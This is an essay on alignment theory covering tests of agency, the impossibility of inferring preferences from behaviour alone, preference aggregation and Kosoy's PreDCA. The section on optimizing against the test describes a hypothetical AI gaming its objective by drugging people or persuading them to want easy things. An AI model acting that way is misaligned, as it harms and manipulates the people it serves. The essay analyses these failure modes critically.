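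In *The Plan* (2025), John Wentworth proposes looking through an AI's learned internal concepts for a good target and redirecting the AI's search towards it. This depends on natural abstractions, which are concepts that different systems arrive at independently because those concepts help them predict the same world. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes mathematical conditions under which a variable in one agent's model approximately matches a variable in another's. If "human" meets these conditions, developers may not need a test of agency to find people.

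An AI that has identified the right person to learn from would still face what Wentworth calls the pointers problem. People's values concern things in their own models of the world, and they usually can't observe those things directly. In *The Pointers Problem*, an AI shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks for a ranking. A genocide is taking place in one of them, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks the worlds about equally and the AI learns the wrong preference. What someone cares about may also have no counterpart in the AI's model. For example, a person might want their ancestors' spirits to be at peace, while the AI's model contains no spirits.

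### The case that the disagreement is harmless

The tests disagree about thermostats, rivers and markets, but an AI that serves people doesn't need to know whether a river is an agent. Ordinary adults qualify as agents under every serious test, and they are the people the AI is meant to serve. With non-humans removed, all the tests would give the AI the same list of agents.

The earlier comparison does support the premise, since an adult passed all seven tests. But each pass depends on a condition.

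| Test | What an adult's pass depends on |
|---|---|
| Agent or device | The observer has no mechanistic model that predicts the person much better |
| Causal | The person can find out that their actions have new effects |
| MEG | The candidate goals include one that predicts the person better than chance |
| Optimizing system | The system includes the person's surroundings |
| Markov blanket | An approximate blanket is enough |
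| Self-maintenance | The person is doing something, as opposed to falling or trembling |
| Two-way influence | The person can both sense and affect things |

Most adults meet most of these conditions while awake, so the premise is largely true. It is weakest for Flint's definition, which doesn't single out the person, and uncertain for Kosoy's score, because Kosoy doesn't know how the method would work in practice for humans.

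Even if two tests agree that Ann is an agent, they may ascribe different goals to her or draw her boundary in different places. Her inputs could be the light on her retinas or the electrical signals at the edge of her brain, and an AI that shares her goals might count as part of the same agent.

### One policy, many preferences

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone doesn't determine preferences, even when the AI knows a person's entire policy $\pi$ and how the environment works. To find out what the person wants, the AI has to split $\pi$ into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The only requirement is that $p(R)=\pi$.

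Any reward function can meet this requirement, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs $\pi$. Suppose Ann eats cake every afternoon. She may want cake and be good at getting it, or want to lose weight and lack self-control. She may also want to avoid cake but always do the opposite of what would serve her goal. Watching her in more situations wouldn't show which explanation is true, because the AI already has $\pi$, which specifies what she would do in all of them. Whatever the AI then does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the AI's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

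A preference for simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann identify three degenerate explanations that are about as short as any explanation of the policy can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs $\pi$ regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what $\pi$ prescribes, and does so.
- The person wants to avoid doing what $\pi$ prescribes, and always picks the worst action.

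If someone reverses both the reward and the planner in a reasonable explanation, the result is almost exactly as simple as the original.

A realistic account of a person is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, a degenerate explanation might take 1,010 and a realistic one 1,200. A simplicity prior would then favour the degenerate explanation by a factor of $2^{190}$. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic account is longer, and they acknowledge that this fails in some contrived programming languages.

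Tests of agency avoid the problem only by making assumptions about the planner. Orseau and colleagues assume that people make mistakes at random, and Kosoy assumes that they are good at getting what they want. Kosoy's assumption excludes all three degenerate explanations, but it may lead the AI to conclude that a smoker who has failed to quit wants to smoke. MEG doesn't even exclude the opposite goal, as with the mouse that runs away from cheese. The choice of test can therefore change what the AI thinks Ann wants, even if she counts as an agent under every test.

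Kosoy recognises a related difficulty. An AI can presumably infer a goal precisely only from a near-perfect agent, which hardly needs help. If the agent is less perfect, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of the AI's greater ability. One remedy is to give the AI much faster hardware than the person has.

Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason for despair. People judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what reasonable behaviour looks like. An AI that started with a few of these assumptions might learn the rest from data. But someone has to choose the starting assumptions, because they can't be learned from observation.

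An AI that learns people's preferences correctly may still not be aligned with their values. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) examines the common assumption that it would be, which philosophers increasingly question. Li also quotes a 2025 warning by Khan and colleagues that narrow experiments and selective evidence can give an incomplete picture of how well language models fit different cultures. A model that reproduces one group's questionnaire answers may therefore not represent what that group wants in other settings. Zhou and Ackerman found a similar gap between language models' own choices and their effort.

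### When extra agents change the result

Disagreement about non-human systems also matters if an AI adds up the preferences of everything that passes a test of agency. Suppose a town must choose between a park and a data centre, and every utility function runs from 0 to 1. Each of 100 people would get 0.1 more utility from the park. Five firms would each get 1 more from the data centre, and 20 copies of an AI would each get 0.5 more. The data centre's waste heat would also help 1,000 thermostats keep their rooms at the right temperature, adding 0.01 to the utility of each.

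| Whose preferences count | Total for the park minus total for the data centre |
|---|---|
| People | +10 |
| People and firms | +5 |
| People, firms and AI copies | −5 |
| All of these and the thermostats | −15 |

The decision changes when the test counts the AI copies. Using the same utility scale for everyone also favours simple systems. A firm that cares only about profit has its whole range of utility at stake in this one decision, while people also care about their families, health and work. Oesterheld acknowledges that doubling a utility function doubles its weight in the sum, but sets the problem aside.

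Filtering out everything that isn't human would solve this, but then the concept of "human", rather than the test of agency, would determine whose values the AI learns. Kosoy's proposal also avoids the problem because it counts only the user, but Kosoy leaves extending it to groups as an exercise.

### People the tests may miss

Some people don't meet the conditions that allow a typical adult to pass these tests. Someone with severe dementia may forget each trial before the next, and so fail to adapt when the effects of their actions change. A newborn has few ways to act on its surroundings, and the test of Barandiaran and colleagues doesn't count a kitten as an agent while its mother is warming it. If researchers ever create digital minds whose preferences matter, they might pass every behavioural test but fail the self-maintenance conditions.

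An AI could protect infants because their parents care about them, but an infant whom nobody cared about would be unprotected. For people with dementia, it could use the preferences they had before they became ill, but whether those should override their present wishes is a moral question that no test of agency can settle. Oesterheld's approach handles these cases better because it has no threshold, so a weak sign of a preference still gets some weight.

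### Optimizing against the test

These errors become more serious if an AI optimizes hard. A follow-up post, also titled *The Pointers Problem*, argues that an approximation of human values is almost never good enough for hard optimization, because a powerful search tends to find the cases where the approximation is wrong. It adds that even a perfect model of people's judgements would lead an AI to options that look good to people but may not be good.

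Under Oesterheld's sum, an AI could raise total welfare by creating agents that are easy to satisfy. Suppose a program whose only goal is to keep a light on counts as much as a person and uses a millionth of the resources. With the same resources, the AI would then produce a million times as much welfare by running such programs as by supporting people.

The AI could also change the people who already exist. If it had to serve only systems that pass the causal test, it could reduce its obligations by drugging people so that they stopped adapting to changes. Or it could persuade them to want things that are easy to provide. Kosoy's proposal removes this incentive by using only the user's past from before the AI could affect them. But if the user later changes their mind for good reasons, the AI takes this into account only as far as their earlier goals call for it.

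The AI's search for hypotheses can also turn up some that place it in a simulation whose operators have arranged for it to identify the wrong user. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* argues that a model of human psychology would have to be very precise to exclude these hypotheses, because a large enough search will find impostors that closely resemble humans. Kosoy hopes to prove that the AI and its user would reach similar beliefs, which would exclude hypotheses that the user wouldn't accept.

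### Four replies and their costs

Developers could directly specify which people the AI should serve, using ordinary records or the AI's learned concept of "human". This would include infants and exclude firms, and it wouldn't matter whether a formal test counts thermostats as agents. But it may leave out digital minds whose preferences matter, and it doesn't tell the AI what those people want.

Requiring a system to pass several tests would reduce false positives but exclude more people. Suppose each of three tests wrongly admits 10% of firms and wrongly rejects 5% of people with severe dementia. If the errors are independent, requiring all three would admit only 0.1% of the firms but reject about 14% of the people. Since wrongly rejecting a person does more harm than wrongly admitting a firm, it would be safer to protect anyone who passes even one test, and to require all three only when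 deciding whose preferences to add up.

An AI could also average over the tests, weighting each by the probability that it is right. But the test that counts the most agents can then determine the result. In the town, suppose the AI is 99% confident that only people count and gives a 1% probability to a test that also counts AI copies. With more than 2,000 copies, the average would favour the data centre. Giving each test a fixed share of influence would prevent this, but someone would have to choose the shares. Kosoy suggests combining hypotheses through bargaining between possible users, and something similar might work for tests.

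The last reply is to let people correct the AI when it gets the list or the goals wrong. Kosoy is pessimistic about building this in, because she doesn't consider openness to correction a natural concept and expects it to be hard to formalize. It does make finding people easier, since developers can name a few overseers without any theory of agency. But those overseers can correct only the mistakes they notice, and they would see the same sort of pictures that didn't show the genocide.
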